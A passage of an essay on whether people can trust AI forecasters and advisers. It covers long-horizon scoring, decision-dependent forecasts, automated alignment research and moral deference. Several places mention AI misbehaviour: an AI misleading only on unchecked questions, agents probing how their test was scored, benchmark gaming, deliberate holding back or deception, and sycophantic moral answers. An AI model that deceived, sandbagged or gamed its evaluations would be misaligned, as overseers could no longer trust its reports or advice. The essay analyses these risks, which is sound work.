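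Some organisations already rely on AI forecasters. Hedge funds are the quickest buyers, and the start-up Mantic has worked for the British government, according to The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*. These organisations' trust can be warranted if they follow the forecasters' results each season and would switch if theirs got worse.

### From months to decades

A forecaster can do well on thousands of short-term questions and still be badly wrong about the long run. Suppose the yearly chance of some disaster is 2%. One forecaster knows this, and another thinks it is 1%. Their forecasts for the next four months are 0.67% and 0.33%, so close that their scores will be almost the same. Their forecasts for the next 30 years are 45% and 26%.

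If one forecaster knows the true chance *q* and the other is wrong by *d*, the better one's expected lead reaches the usual threshold for 95% confidence after about

1.645² × 4*q*(1 − *q*) / *d*²

independent questions. This comes to about 6,400 questions of the four-month kind and about 70 of the 30-year kind. No tournament asks 6,400 independent questions about one kind of disaster, and nobody can wait for the answers to 70 questions about the 2050s before making a decision that depends on them.

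Long-run questions are also seldom independent, because many depend on the same few things. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* argues that superforecasters, both human and AI, have underestimated AI progress year after year. In the summer of 2026, for example, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of mathematics' Millennium Problems that year. Some experts reply that these misses may all reflect one large error, since AI's abilities tend to rise together. If so, successes in such a field should be discounted too, because a forecaster who got fifty questions about AI right might have made only one correct judgment, about its overall pace.

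AI forecasters give a percentage for distant questions as readily as for questions about next month. In *A New AI Forecasting Tool, BAAJA, and Spanish Elections*, Hanania describes asking Metaculus's Autocast tool whether AI will kill 80% of humanity by 2100. Scott Alexander, of the blog Astral Codex Ten, asked two systems whether the rate of respiratory infections such as colds would halve in the United States by 2040. One gave a 7% chance and the other 8.8%, while a human superforecaster said 5% to 10%. Their agreement is mildly reassuring, but if they relied on the same sources, they may share the same mistake.

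Alexander then asked about a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI down, a cause his own movement has given much money and effort. The systems put the chance at 1% and 2.2%. He decided the question was probably outside their competence, but admitted it looked bad to reject the first forecast that challenged him. His reason is good, but it applies just as well to the forecast about colds, which he had found encouraging. People could avoid this inconsistency by deciding, before they see the forecasts, which questions they will defer to AI on.

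Researchers could get some evidence sooner by removing all knowledge of recent decades from a model and asking it to forecast what happened. Astral Codex Ten calls this the dream experiment. It would be difficult, since a single document from the wrong year could reveal an answer, and recent history would supply only one sequence of events to predict. Yann Riviere of Mantic told Hindustan Times that people probably still forecast better than AI over periods of years, but competent AI forecasters are too new for anyone to have tested this rigorously.

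### Forecasts that change what happens

Advice about a decision changes what people do, which can hide the adviser's mistakes. Weather forecasts don't have this problem, because they don't change the weather. Imagine that an AI reviews 100 proposed factories, half of which would succeed. It recommends 20, the company builds only those, and all of them succeed. The AI's record is perfect, but it rejected 30 factories that would have succeeded, and nobody will find out which ones. The company could uncover such errors by building a few rejected factories chosen at random, but a government can't test advice about wars or treaties that way.

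Decision-makers also need forecasts of what would happen under each option. Astral Codex Ten reports that AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions than on ordinary ones when FRI tested them about a year earlier. Even a correct answer can mislead a decision-maker. For example, fires with more firefighters at the scene tend to cause more damage, because cities send more firefighters to large fires. A forecaster could therefore accurately predict heavy damage wherever a city sends a large crew, but a mayor who responded by sending smaller crews would increase the damage.

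FRI is using Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilisations, to study the problem. Researchers can return to a saved game, change one decision and play on many times, which shows what the decision caused. A good result would show that an AI can reason about causes in a world with fixed rules, but it would still be uncertain whether the same AI could do so for a real economy.

A scoring rule encourages honesty only when somebody will eventually compute the score. If a system or its maker cared about the result of a decision, the system could answer thousands of scored questions honestly and mislead on the one that nobody could check. This possibility should be taken seriously because the Hugging Face agents tried to find out how their test was scored.

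A company that trades on its own AI's forecasts could profit by selling customers a slightly wrong forecast and betting against them. FutureSearch uses its AI's forecasts to trade on Kalshi, and Preseen's developer has done the same with its own. Alexander argues that AI forecasters, unlike traders in a prediction market, are not after the user's money, but the people who run them could be. There is no sign that either has misled customers for this purpose, but published records of the forecasts sold would make such cheating easier to notice.

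### Research done by AI

AI-run research lies between short forecasts and long-run strategy, because people can check some results quickly and others only with a great deal of expert work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested AI agents on research whose results can be checked quickly. The work, from Anthropic's fellowship programme, covered ten ways models misbehave, including deception and sycophancy. The agents proposed training methods and data to improve a model's results on several safety benchmarks at once without making it much less capable.

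The best methods significantly reduced all ten failures. They also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not used, in longer conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. These checks matter because an agent that optimises a benchmark may improve the score without fixing the fault. Agents that started from human researchers' ideas did no better, and Chen and colleagues suggest the agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers.

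That conclusion holds only for part of the work, because people had already identified the ten failures and built ways to measure them. This is much of the guidance a researcher needs, and the word "well-characterized" in the title reflects it.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, published by Kirgis and co-authors in July 2026, was less encouraging. Agents worked on questions from two unpublished papers and did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to estimate a failure rate, and authors may be strict about work on their own subject. Still, the study suggests that engineering is easier for agents than producing a result an expert will accept.

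Delegating work to AI agents can save time even when many of their results are bad. If an expert needs 30 days to produce a result and 3 days to check one, and half of the agents' results are sound, she gets a sound result for every 6 days of checking, on average. But if her checks miss a fifth of the unsound ones, 10 of every 60 results she accepts will be wrong. Other researchers may then build on the wrong results, and faster agents would make this happen sooner unless the checking also improved.

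### Proposals for trusting AI on strategy

Long-run strategy has no benchmark and no expert who already knows the answer. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers a closely related problem in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). Some alignment research is empirical, so experiments can correct it, but some is conceptual and produces arguments about systems that don't exist yet. People can evaluate AI's work by examining the output or the process that produced it, including how developers trained the system. Carlsmith would begin with empirical research and use what people learn there about evaluating AI to help with conceptual research.

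This is probably the best order, because researchers would develop their checking methods on problems where mistakes are visible. They could, for instance, have an AI criticise arguments that contain a hidden flaw and count how many flaws it finds. But good results would justify trusting it on strategy only if flaws in strategic arguments resembled those in the test. The AI would also have to search just as thoroughly when nobody knew the answer, and Carlsmith treats the possibility that a system deliberately holds back or deceives as a separate obstacle.

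Lukas Finnveden's *What's important in "AI for epistemics"?* (2024) discusses how AI will affect people's ability to find out what is true. Finnveden wants AI to be good at finding the truth, and people to use and trust it appropriately. He favours methods that help people reach true conclusions over methods that can persuade them of anything, true or false.

Researchers can measure that difference without waiting decades. They could give people an AI's arguments on questions with known answers, hide the answers, and compare how often the arguments convince people of true and false conclusions. But this test doesn't show whether the results hold for strategic decisions, because a false claim about the 2050s may be much easier to defend than one about last year.

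*Truthful AI* (2021), by Owain Evans, Lukas Finnveden and others, proposes standards for what AI systems may assert. Institutions would evaluate systems before and after release and hold them to account for negligent falsehoods, meaning false statements a system could feasibly have avoided. An AI adviser that met such a standard would be much safer to consult, since most strategic advice depends on claims about costs, history and other checkable facts.

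Advice can be bad even if every statement in it is true, because the adviser may have left something out. If a plan depends on ten independent claims and each has a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is about 60% (0.95¹⁰). The plan's central claim, that it will turn out better than the alternatives, is usually the one that no institution can check. Evans and his co-authors also recognise that a body with the power to judge truth could abuse it.

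None of these proposals replaces the missing feedback, but human strategists don't have it either. A government that refuses AI's advice on a 30-year plan will take somebody else's, and few ministers have a scored record of any kind. Suppose that people would choose the better of two options 60% of the time and an honest AI would choose it 70% of the time, but there is a chance *m* that the AI is misleading them into the worse one. If an ordinary mistake costs 1 and being misled costs *k*, following the AI is better when

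*m* < 0.1 / (*k* − 0.3)

If being misled is no worse than an honest mistake, people should follow the AI unless the chance of deception is above 14%. If it is ten times as bad, the limit falls to about 1%. Nobody can measure these numbers for long-run strategy, but the comparison shows that refusing advice can be more dangerous than following it, and that refusal is easiest to defend where a mistake would be catastrophic.

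People can also use an AI's advice without accepting its conclusion. They can ask it for considerations they have missed and check the most important ones, or ask a rival company's system to criticize the plan. They can favor reversible steps and have the AI commit to forecasts for the first year or two. Early forecasts are a weak test when a danger develops slowly, as the example of the two disaster forecasters shows, but a plan that has already gone wrong in its second year is worth reconsidering.

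### Deferring on questions of value

Alexander suggests that forecasting could give AI systems a neutral basis for having opinions, since a benchmark can show which way of reasoning best predicts events. That could settle disputes over what a policy would do. But many strategic disagreements are about what people should want, and no later event can settle whether a policy was worth adopting or whether people should trust AI.

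Some philosophers think it is a mistake to defer on moral questions even to a reliable adviser. Alison Hills, in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), imagines Eleanor, who has begun to wonder about eating meat. Instead of thinking it through, she asks a trustworthy friend, who tells her that it is wrong, and she believes it. Hills grants that Eleanor may now know that eating meat is wrong. But Eleanor lacks moral understanding, a grasp of the reasons that would let her explain why it is wrong and work out similar cases herself. Hills argues that people need such understanding to do the right thing for the right reasons, and that they can't get it just by taking someone's word.

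In *The Puzzle of Pure Moral Deference* (2009), Sarah McGrath asks why it seems odd to accept a moral view on someone's word but not to accept a fact that way. She has also pointed out that people have no independent way to check who is a moral expert. They can check a weather forecaster's predictions against the weather, but they can check an adviser's moral judgements only against other moral judgements.

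Other philosophers defend moral deference. Paulina Sliwa's *In Defense of Moral Testimony* (2012) notes that people often ask friends for moral advice, and that doing so can be a sensible response to their own limits. David Enoch's *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014) argues that someone who relies on her own judgement, knowing that another person is more likely to be right, increases the risk of wronging other people. It adds that her wish to understand the matter herself is a poor excuse if other people suffer for her mistake.

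Enoch's argument seems stronger than Hills's when other people bear the consequences and there is no time to think. A doctor with five minutes to decide which patient gets the last ventilator should take reliable advice and work on her understanding later. With more time, following advice and gaining understanding conflict less, because an adviser can give its reasons as well as its verdict. Eleanor could ask an AI for the best arguments on both sides and come to understand the question better, but she would have to remember that AI can also argue persuasively for false conclusions.

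But Enoch's argument applies only if one knows that the adviser is more reliable, and as McGrath points out, this is hard to know. It is harder with an AI than with a friend. People can at least see whether a friend keeps promises and treats others decently when doing so is against her own interests. An AI's moral answers come partly from training on what users and raters approved of, so its agreement with them is weak evidence that its answers are right. Ruth relied on a monthly audit of her assistant's accuracy, but even she couldn't use one here, because no auditor could publish a figure for moral accuracy that people with different values would accept.

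Auditors could still check a system's moral advice for some clear faults, such as factual errors or inconsistent treatment of similar cases. They could also present the same dilemma twice, posing as users who favour opposite answers. If the system agrees with both, its verdict depends on who is asking, and neither user has a reason to defer to it.
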